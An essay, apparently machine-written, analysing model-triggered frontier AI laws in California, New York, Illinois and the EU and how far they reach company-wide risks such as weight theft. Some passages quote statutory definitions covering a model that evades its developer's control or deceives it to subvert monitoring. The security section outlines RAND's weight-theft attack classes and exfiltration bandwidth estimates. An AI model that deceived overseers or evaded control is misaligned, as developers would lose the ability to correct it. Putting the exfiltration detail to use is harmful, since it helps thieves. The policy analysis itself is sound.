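# Organization-wide risks and the reach of model-triggered AI laws

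## The laws and how a model triggers them

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies developing the most capable general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one, and the European Union's AI Act contains similar rules. All of them use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to determine which companies have these duties. The laws are model-triggered because their duties apply only once a company trains or releases a large enough model.

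Organization-wide risks from advanced AI depend less on any one model than on the company around it. They depend on how well the company guards its systems, whom it hires, what it does with unreleased models, what it chooses to research, and who can overrule its chief executive. Laws triggered by a model vary in how much they can do about these risks, and following a single event through each law shows the differences.

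### One theft under five laws

Suppose a company with $3 billion in yearly revenue finishes training its best model in March, after 3 × 10^26 operations, and plans to release it in June. In April, intruders copy the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so they now have the model too. Nobody has been harmed so far.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The act, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a covered company to publish a description of how it secures unreleased weights and to follow it. The state could sue if the company broke these commitments, but the company would have to report a theft of weights only if the theft resulted in death or bodily injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, leads to the same result. So does Illinois's SB 315, although it does not require the published description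 until 2028.

SB 1047, an older California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required security controls before training began. Its definition of a safety incident included any theft of weights that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. The EU's approach is closer to this bill. A company that has signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice commits to protecting a model of this size until it makes the model public or retires it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It also has to report serious incidents, which include the exfiltration of weights under the Code.

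Four of these five laws set the same compute threshold, so the threshold cannot explain why their results differ. Each rule has three parts. The trigger determines whom the rule covers. The object is what the company must do and to what, such as testing a model or locking a server room. The moment is when the duty falls due, which could be the start of training, the day of release or the end of each quarter. In the April theft, every trigger covers the company in time, but California's incident rule still fails because its object is injury. A duty that began only at release would have failed because it came two months too late.

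A law triggered by a model can regulate things other than models, just as an employment law that applies only to companies with fifty or more employees can regulate fire exits.

### How the laws came about

SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, set the pattern for model-triggered laws. It applied to models that took 10^26 operations and at least $100 million to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers would have had to be able to switch off models they directly controlled and to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable for harm, the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, and his main objection was to the trigger. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he questioned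 whether cost and compute should set the threshold at all, and warned that a focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. His argument was about which models a law should cover, and it did not settle whether laws should be triggered by models at all.

Newsom then asked three academics and policy experts to lead a study of the question. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advised lawmakers to include ways to change them, and even to replace the metric itself. SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025, a year after the veto, and kept the vetoed bill's compute figure. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend that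 the legislature change them.

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the concessions lawmakers made in response to opposition to the bill. They dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million, and limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually result in harm. That last change appears to be why the April theft goes unreported.

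New York narrowed its law in a similar way within a few months. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the first version prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required annual audits, and had its own section protecting employees who raised safety concerns. The amendments removed all three provisions and replaced them mostly with text from California's law. Registration for large developers has opened, with a deadline of January 1, 2027, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November. Some summaries still describe the old law. *Illinois Enacts AI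 Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists a test of $100 million in compute costs and a threshold of 100 casualties for New York, but neither appears in the amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Law firms' accounts differ slightly on when its duties begin. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts disclosure to the state and whistleblower protection in 2027 and "framework and audit obligations" in 2028, without making clear when the other duties begin. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) applies the later date only to the framework and the audit. The statute supports this narrower reading. Section 99 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* brings the whole act into force on January 1, 2027,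 and only sections 10(a), on the framework, and 10(d), on audits, have a starting date in 2028. Transparency reports and summaries of risk from internal use may have been taken for 2028 duties because they are also in section 10, which is headed "Frontier AI framework", but their subsections contain no later date. They therefore begin in 2027, along with incident reports, disclosure statements and the whistleblower rules.

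During 2027, Illinois requires a large developer's transparency report to summarize risk assessments carried out under the developer's framework, but does not yet require the framework itself. In practice the company will have one, because California requires it.

The EU's counterpart to a frontier model is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the law presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The rules have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and models on the market before that date have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026, by demanding information, obtaining access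 to models or ordering recalls.

Companies can use the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the code's Safety and Security chapter covers models in the systemic-risk class. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a signatory must finalize its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the threshold, and at least two weeks before launch. However, the Act binds companies as providers, meaning companies that put models on the EU market. Duties that apply before release therefore seem secure if a company plans to launch in Europe, but much less so if it never intends to sell the model there.

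### Whom the laws cover

New York and Illinois copied SB 53's definitions almost word for word. Under those definitions, a frontier model is a foundation model (one trained on broad data, built for general output and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company that uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning exceeds the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. Cooley points out that companies modifying frontier models may also need to check whether the law covers them.

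A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to, and in California and New York an intention to use that much compute is enough. Coverage therefore begins on the first day of the training run, long before release. Read literally, the California and New York laws cover a company permanently once it "has trained" a frontier model. Illinois uses the present tense ("trains, or initiates the training of"), so a company that has stopped might argue that it is no longer covered.

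A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties that bear on how a company runs itself fall only on this group. Earlier versions of the laws measured money differently:

| Law | Compute line | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10^26 | Training cost of $100 million |
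| RAISE Act as first signed (2025) | 10^26 | Compute cost above $100 million for the model; developer's compute spending above $5 million on one model and $100 million in total |
| SB 53 (in force 2026) | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| RAISE Act as amended (in force 2027) | 10^26 | Same as SB 53 |
| SB 315 (in force 2027) | 10^26 | Same as SB 53 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | 10^25 | None |

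Suppose an established company and a young laboratory each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2027. The company had $3 billion in revenue in 2026. The laboratory has raised $5 billion from investors and spends $300 million of it on this training run, but it had only $20 million in revenue. Both are frontier developers, but only the company is a large one, because money raised from investors does not count as revenue.

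The company must publish and follow a safety framework, regularly send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, and include risk assessments in its transparency reports. The laboratory must report critical safety incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. It has to publish a transparency report only when it releases a model, and that report is short, covering matters such as supported languages and intended uses. In California and Illinois, it must not retaliate against safety staff who report dangers. But in all three states, the civil penalties for missing reports and misleading statements apply only to large developers.

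The laboratory would have met the money tests in SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, which were based on spending. The switch to revenue exempts small firms, but it also exempts this laboratory. That fits poorly with SB 53's instruction to the Department of Technology to keep the definition of a large frontier developer focused on "well-resourced" developers, since a laboratory with $5 billion in the bank is surely well resourced. If a big corporation controlled the laboratory, the corporation's revenue would count and the laboratory would meet the test, but the revenue of an investor without control would not count. The EU has no money test, so its systemic-risk rules would apply as soon as the laboratory brought the model to the European market. They would also apply to any company that trained a model at 5 × 10^25 and brought it to that market. No American state law applies at that level,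 whatever the company earns.

### What the duties are about

Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Sharing a model mainly for development or evaluation does not count, and neither does any use by the company's own staff. The transparency report is due at deployment, so a company could use a model internally for a year, and have it write most of the company's code, without owing a transparency report on it.

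Other duties do not wait for deployment, but nearly all of them pass through the definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

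- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It also does not count a fall in a company's share value as lost property.

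Because the definition includes the words "storage" and "use", it covers models inside the company, well before release. The requirement that a model *do* something narrows the definition. Even if stolen weights were worth far more than $1 billion, the theft alone would not qualify, because the loss has to arise from the model's conduct. The risk of what the model may do in the thief's hands does qualify.

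A critical safety incident, the event that a developer must report, is any of these four:

1. unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
3. loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

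Only deception by the model counts before anyone has suffered harm. SB 53's whistleblower chapter contains a second, wider definition. Under it, a theft of weights also counts if it leads to property damage, and the model need not be above the compute threshold. This definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects, but it does not widen the duty to report.

The broadest duty is the frontier AI framework, which AGORA's text of SB 53 defines as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must write it, publish it, implement it and comply with it. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects:

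1. building national, international and industry-consensus standards into the framework;
2. setting and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying mitigations on the basis of those assessments;
4. reviewing assessments and mitigations before deciding to deploy a model or to use it extensively inside the company;
5. using third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
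6. revisiting and updating the framework;
7. cybersecurity to keep insiders and outsiders from modifying or transferring unreleased weights;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. internal governance to ensure that the company carries all this out;
10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

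Illinois has the same list. New York's differs in its opening words, which require the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject. Besides thresholds and mitigations, which concern models, the list includes cybersecurity, internal governance and internal use, which concern the company, even though only a model can trigger the statute. The list also has gaps. The cybersecurity item, for example, covers model weights but does not mention the unpublished training methods that a rival might value as much.

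### Four kinds of reach

A law that covers a company may still do very little about a particular risk. "Reach" here means what the law does about that risk, and there are four possibilities. The simplest is that the law does nothing. For example, SB 53's ten subjects do not include the direction of a company's research, so a company can change that direction without mentioning it in its framework.

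A law may instead require the company to describe its approach and follow it, as the framework duty does. SB 53 prescribes no particular standards, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed, and leaves developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. The duty still has some force, because a large developer that departs from its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million in California, and from 2028 in Illinois an outside auditor will check whether it has complied. But the company decides what to promise, so it can make its framework vague, or weaken a strict one later if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

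Reporting to an authority is a different kind of reach because it sends information outside the company. The state learns of an incident or receives a summary of an internal assessment, and can then act on the information or pass it on. The report does not by itself require the company to change anything, and a narrow definition of what is reportable can leave the duty with no effect, as in the April theft.

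The most demanding laws set a standard that the company must meet regardless of what it has promised. For example, the first RAISE Act banned deployments that created an unreasonable risk, and the EU Code commits signatories to proceed with development and deployment only if they find the systemic risks acceptable. Each signatory to the Code still writes and justifies its own criteria for what is acceptable, although the EU's AI Office sees the unredacted framework.

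One law can combine several of these, and it can cover two aspects of the same event differently. For the April theft, SB 53 requires the company to describe its security and follow that description, but requires it to notify the state only if someone is hurt. The EU Code sets a standard for the security and requires the company to report the breach.

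## Why some risks belong to the company and not to a model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest case for writing AI law around companies in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published between the veto of SB 1047 and the signing of SB 53. They propose an entity-based rule, which imposes duties on a company once it has a stated property, such as a certain level of yearly research spending. They argue that training compute is a poor way to decide whom to regulate, and that rules about models overlook dangers that come from how a company runs. The second reason can be right even if the first is wrong.

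### The argument for starting from the company

Lawmakers usually choose between regulating AI models and regulating what people do with them. Ball and Ramakrishnan think rules on use are poorly suited to frontier risks. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users can hardly detect this and may be the ones it deceives. Rules on use also apply widely. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans or insurance. On their reading, an employer might have had to complete an impact assessment just for advertising a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

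The first objection to model-based rules is about using training compute as a stand-in for danger. A threshold on training compute doesn't count inference compute, the computing power a model uses to answer each question. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was trained to reason before it answers, and it does better with more inference compute. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold.

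Counting the operations is also difficult. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, or restart a failed run from an earlier checkpoint, and lawmakers have to decide whether that computing counts. They also have to decide whether a small but powerful model is covered if its developer used a covered model to find the more efficient architecture behind it. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such questions have answers, but they worry that the answers will be intricate, will change quickly and may differ between states, so that the same model could be covered in one state and not in a neighboring one.

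A legislature could instead have duties begin once a model shows a dangerous property, such as a robust tendency to deceive, but developers would then have a reason not to look for such properties.

The paper finds a better pattern in banking. American law regulates banks and insurers largely as institutions, with different rules for different sizes, but it regulates medicines drug by drug. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to how the risks change over time. A drug does not normally become more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. They liken frontier AI to banking because a widely used system faces constantly changing attacks and stays safe only if its developer keeps monitoring it.

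The comparison with a bank fits some models better than others. A company can alter or neglect a model that runs on its own servers at any time, much as a bank can mismanage an account. Once anyone can download a model's weights, the developer has no control over the copies, and the model is more like a drug already on the shelf. Drug law, however, covers manufacturers as well as drugs. Approval applies to a particular drug, but American law also sets standards for manufacturers' plants and requires them to admit inspectors.

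### Five cases

The paper gives several examples of risks that rules about models would miss, some more closely related to models than others.

In one scenario, a developer guards a powerful research secret carelessly, and a foreign adversary steals it and builds strong models of its own. This risk doesn't depend on any model the developer has, because the thief takes no weights and the developer may not have used the method yet. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that anyone could describe in advance the secrets that need guarding, and trying to list them in a law might give valuable ones away.

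In another case, the developer fails to vet its staff, and someone sabotages the company's safety-critical systems. This risk depends on both the company and a model, because the hiring failure has nothing to do with a model but the size of the harm usually does. Disabling the monitoring of a capable agent with access to the company's code could do far more harm than disabling it for a weak chatbot.

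A developer might also quietly abolish an internal safeguard, such as a committee with the power to stop a release. This may cause no immediate harm, but it makes the company more likely to mishandle any later danger, whichever model or secret is involved. I would therefore class it as a company risk, even if a model eventually does the damage.

The paper's other two cases are about models in combination. A developer could run dozens or hundreds of small models in parallel, each trained with less compute than the threshold. Running more copies doesn't increase the training compute that is counted, so a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations stays at a fifth of the American threshold even when five hundred copies share a task. The danger depends on the models together rather than on any single one, and the company matters less than in the other cases because outsiders can build such systems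 too. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) points to several third parties that have built systems for finding software vulnerabilities on top of language models. A rule about systems would therefore fit this case at least as well as a rule about companies.

A developer might own a highly capable autonomous agent that has no unpublished data on biological threats, and a much weaker model that has some. Each may be fairly safe alone, but the two could be dangerous if connected. Whether anyone connects them depends on the company's access rules, so testing each model separately could miss a danger that inspecting those rules would reveal.

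### A law's trigger and its object

Ball and Ramakrishnan write of the stolen secret, the unvetted staff and the abolished safeguard that directives about a developer's handling of its models "will not address any such failure mode". That is true, but almost by definition, since a duty about models is not a duty about hiring. It does not follow that a law triggered by a model cannot regulate hiring. A legislature can choose a law's trigger and its object separately:

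| | Object: a model | Object: the company |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger: a model's training compute** | SB 53's transparency report on a newly deployed model | SB 53's duty to describe internal governance and follow the description |
| **Trigger: the company's research spending** | A possible duty to publish how each public model should behave | A possible duty to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board |

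Both examples in the bottom row come from the Carnegie paper. The strong claim that model-triggered rules cannot reach risks in the company itself would be true only if the top-right cell were empty.

The authors concede that a law triggered by a model can still address company-wide risks. They describe a statute that would apply to any developer that had trained one model with 10^26 operations, and would then regulate the developer's governance or its detection of insider threats. They expect such a law to have many of the benefits of an entity-based rule and some of the drawbacks of a compute trigger, and they think it could be a sensible intermediate step. Less than three months later, California enacted a similar law, SB 53, whose trigger is partly entity-based because it includes a revenue test.

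Some of the five cases look different under SB 53. If a company's published framework promises a safety committee and the company secretly dissolves it, the company has broken its duty to follow the framework, and the state can sue. If the framework never mentioned the committee, dissolving it probably breaks no rule. The law may also cover the case of the agent and the weaker model. It excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software only if the frontier model did not materially contribute, which implies that harm from a frontier agent using another model's data can count.

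The objection from o1-mini is also weaker when a law's duties concern the company. The threshold then only has to identify the right companies, and one large model is enough to bring a company under the law, even if its smaller models fall below the threshold.

### What a model trigger still leaves out

Three gaps remain, and they have different causes.

The widest gap comes from the definition of harm, because the state laws count only a few listed acts by a frontier model. A stolen research secret is not a model, so its theft falls outside the definition, even if a rival later uses it to train something dangerous. A swarm of small models also falls outside, even at a company the law fully covers, because none of them is a frontier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer that uses a powerful model internally to make money on the financial markets, where the risk depends partly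 on the company's other systems, its strategies and its staff. Lawful trading would not be among the listed acts, even if it did billions of dollars of damage. A legislature could fix all of this without changing the 10^26 threshold. A law with a spending trigger would have the same gap if it kept the same definition of harm.

A model-based trigger does leave out companies that never cross the threshold. A company could spend $1.5 billion in a year on AI research and train dozens of models, the largest with 8 × 10^25 operations. It may hold valuable secrets and employ people who could sabotage its systems, but none of the three state laws would cover it until it planned or began a training run above the threshold. An entity-based rule could cover it before then.

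Other duties fall due when a model is released. SB 53 requires a transparency report at deployment, so the law has to distinguish a new model from a modified old one. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and build software around existing models, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that any definition will keep up. They would have companies report regularly on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything they are training, storing or deploying, and report major risky decisions in between. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that a vague boundary between a model and the system around it similarly leads to misplaced duties and gaps in enforcement, though it accepts some vagueness as long as an identifiable entity bears each duty. Regular reporting is a good answer, but a law can require it without a research-spending trigger, as SB 53 does with its regular summaries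 of risk from internal use.

### Compute or spending

The case for an entity trigger therefore rests mostly on which companies each trigger would cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered research means developing or training advanced models on broad data, with the express or foreseeable aim of matching or surpassing typical human cognition across a wide range of tasks. They offer this wording only as an illustration, and say lawmakers could change the figure or count only spending on compute. They expect such a trigger to need updating less often than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. A high figure would also spare startups and save regulators'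 scarce time.

Defenders of compute thresholds, most of whom wrote before the Carnegie paper, propose a more limited use of compute than critics suppose. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give several reasons to use it. Compute rises with a model's capabilities and so, roughly, with risk. Developers can calculate it easily and estimate it before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. Developers who cut compute to evade a threshold usually get a worse model. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also exempts small developers. Heim and Koessler would use compute only as an initial filter to identify models for regulators to examine, and would let evaluations determine which safeguards each model needs. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reaches the same position and adds that the law needs a way to update the threshold.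 *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the burden is light, since only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published the month after Newsom's veto, argues for compute thresholds over the alternatives. Without some filter, regulators would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, which many startups could not survive. Other filters, such as a model's number of users, often can't be measured until after deployment, and spending on a model tracks its performance less closely than compute does.

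That last argument is strong for choosing which models to test but weaker for finding companies whose secrets, staff and governance deserve attention, because the size of a company's whole research program may matter more than the size of its largest training run.

Other writers think the law should focus on models. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) commented on a draft of California's report on frontier AI policy in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). It accepted that compute thresholds can become obsolete but called thresholds useful and necessary. LawAI argued that the "characteristics of the models themselves, not their creators" set foundation models apart, and that the creators vary a great deal. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, would keep frontier laws focused on models with exceptionally dangerous capabilities. It would define those models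 by capability and update the definition as the technology changes. Both positions make sense for dangers that come from what a model can do, but neither helps much if someone steals a training method.

Inference is the hardest problem for a compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount of inference compute usually lets a developer cut training compute about a hundredfold. A training run of 10^24 operations could then produce roughly the capabilities that would otherwise take 10^26. They find further savings in fine-tuning, reusing one model to train another, and enlarging an existing model, and they propose a fix for each. For inference, they propose that regulators take it into account when calculating the threshold. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025)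 suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps at 10^24, for models whose later training lets them benefit from heavy inference.

Heim and Koessler, writing shortly before o1 appeared, expected improvements after the main training run to be equivalent to at most a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They suggested a safety margin of about tenfold, which would not cover a hundredfold saving. They also expected the largest models to stay ahead because such improvements help them too, and this argument still has some merit. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that many of the best-known demonstrations of what added software can do used models at or near the frontier. They conclude that rules about models should be supplemented, not replaced. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) likewise considers training thresholds a useful first screen that cannot govern what happens after training.

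The counting problems look more manageable. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes answers to several questions that the Carnegie paper later raised. It recommends that developers count the work of curating data and any teacher model whose outputs train a smaller one. They should also count repeated computations and abandoned branches, because leaving these out would let them hide much of their development from regulators. A spending trigger raises similar questions, such as how much of an engineer's salary is "covered research" when the engineer spends half the week on a product.

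Ball and Ramakrishnan first consider the objection that a company could escape regulation by splitting itself up or rearranging its accounts. Toner and Fist, summarizing workshops at two Washington think tanks, describe similar behavior in banking, where some customers break large payments into smaller ones because banks must report transactions above $10,000. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to handle divided companies. Courts can disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners, bankruptcy judges can pool the assets and debts of related firms, and labor and banking law have tests for businesses under common control. They add that a sham would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. I find this reply convincing about splitting, and state laws already count affiliates' revenue together. I find it less convincing about accounts,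 since a company can relabel research as product development without creating a new entity.

The other objection is that smaller firms may build dangerous models. The California report, by Bommasani and colleagues, called generic thresholds based on a developer's properties "generally undesirable" partly for this reason, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small entity with a hugely influential model. It also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI can look small by ordinary measures such as headcount, while a very large company in another industry can look large even if it is only trying out AI. The report came out shortly before the Carnegie paper. The proposed trigger avoids the problem with headcount because it counts only spending on advanced AI research, but it could still miss small developers of influential models, such as DeepSeek.

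Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that an entity-based rule will not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely, but they say it will still be necessary because the most advanced developers will continue to pose risks of their own. If only a few firms were trailing the frontier, a separate entity-based rule might cover them. Otherwise, the options include strict limits on using and possessing powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty, and heavy investment in making infrastructure harder to attack. They admit they have no very good answer. Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, cite the Carnegie paper and regard rules on organizations as a foundation for other rules. They too warn that such rules work poorly for openly released models and scattered development, and add that licensing could favor established companies and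 that compliance could turn into box-ticking.

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, objects to size tests. Its *what counts as an ai startup* describes a company with few employees that reached $500 million in annualized revenue after about 15 months. The firm complains that California's law would put this company in the same class as Google, and it would rather regulate harmful use than size. A trigger based on research spending would exempt such a company only until its research budget passed the threshold. But fast growth is also a reason to ask whether a company's security and internal controls have kept up.

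Any law that regulates the company risks becoming a box-ticking exercise, whatever triggers it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research on how companies practice responsible AI, recommends that regulation help build organizational capacity as well as govern models and documents. It also recommends less emphasis on exhaustive reporting and more on accountability within the part of the organization that makes decisions.

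Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for triggers that combine compute and spending. The reach of such a law depends largely on whether it joins them with "and" or with "or". SB 53 joins its compute and revenue tests with "and", so the heavier duties apply only to a company that meets both. If a law instead covered any company that had trained a model above 10^26 operations or had spent $1 billion on research, it would reach a well-funded laboratory with a large model and hardly any revenue, as well as the company with a $1.5 billion research budget and no model above the threshold. It would still not cover a small firm that had a dangerous model but fell below both thresholds.

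## Theft of model weights and attacks on company infrastructure

Of the risks that depend on how a company runs, weight theft is the most closely tied to a model, because the model itself is stolen. But preventing it depends much less on the model than on login systems, office software, data-center doors and how careful employees are. A law that only required companies to test their models would cover none of these.

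### What a thief gains

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights gets the model without the months and enormous computing power needed to train it. The weights are a large file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. A company that serves a model over the internet can watch for dangerous requests, suspend accounts or withdraw the model, but it has none of these controls over a copy on someone else's machines. The thief can also retrain the copy to stop it refusing harmful requests, at a small fraction of the original training cost.

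Events in June 2026 suggest how valuable such a copy might be. Anthropic had tightly limited access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and had widely released only a restricted version called Fable. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that in tests the tool had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. He attributed this claim to the head of the National Security Agency. The same month, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its latest models. Anthropic complied by disabling them for every customer, which it could not have done with a stolen copy.

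More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives objected to the order, partly because they thought the Mythos models were good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting software flaws. If they are right, a thief would gain less from stealing the weights, since other tools can do similar work. The value of stolen weights depends on how far the model is ahead of the best publicly downloadable one, so it falls as downloadable models improve.

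An intruder may also prefer to change the weights rather than steal them. A company that unknowingly released a tampered model would distribute the intruder's changes to all its customers.

### Where the copies sit

A company usually has more than one copy of its best model. The training cluster regularly saves snapshots of the weights so that a crash doesn't waste weeks of work. Researchers make copies for experiments and tests, and backups add more. Inference servers, the machines that answer users' questions, have to load the weights into memory, often in several parts of the world. Many of these servers belong to a cloud provider.

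A thief needs only the least protected copy of a model's weights. Machines that hold no weights also matter if an intruder can use them to reach machines that do. Suppose a company keeps its newest model on a hardened cluster and an older one on an ordinary cluster, and one login service controls both. An intruder who takes over that service can enter either cluster as an administrator, so the newer model's extra protections achieve little. A weakness in a system that several models share puts all of them at risk, and a company can't fix it by spending more on protecting one model.

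Large model files are harder to steal because they take longer to transfer. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. At 1 gigabit per second, the transfer takes 8,000 seconds, about 2.2 hours, so a thief could finish overnight. Capping outgoing traffic from machines that hold weights at 10 megabits per second would extend this to 800,000 seconds, just over nine days, giving the security team time to notice a steady stream of data going to an unfamiliar address. Anthropic announced early limits on such traffic in May 2025.

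A cap on outgoing traffic suits a training cluster, which needs to send out little data, better than it suits inference servers, which have to send out answers. An answer of 700 words takes up about 4 kilobytes. A site that sends 10,000 of them a second needs 320 megabits per second, and a terabyte could leave through a connection of that size in about seven hours, or half that if the thief first compresses each weight to half a byte. The company can instead set a limit for each machine, or check whether traffic matches the number of answers. A traffic cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk.

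### RAND's attack classes and security levels

The research organization RAND set out the threats in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the safety and security chapter of the EU Code, name RAND's report as guidance against which companies can describe their own security. RAND identified 38 ways to get at weights and grouped them into nine classes:

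- running unauthorized code on the company's systems, usually through a software flaw;
- using stolen or guessed credentials;
- subverting the system that decides who has access;
- bypassing the main security system altogether;
- attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing parts of a model from its answers;
- gaining a significant foothold in the company's data or networks;
- physically getting to the machines;
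- supply-chain attacks, which come through a vendor's software or hardware;
- human intelligence, such as bribing or blackmailing employees.

Only one of the nine is peculiar to AI. A bank or an arms manufacturer would recognize the rest.

RAND also defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attack it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
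|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
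| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable agencies | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND thought that companies could not yet reach SL5 and would need help from national security agencies to do so.

Companies publish little about where they stand on this scale. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its new protections were mainly meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, which roughly corresponds to SL3. Since then, the most direct evidence has come from outsiders who got into companies' systems.

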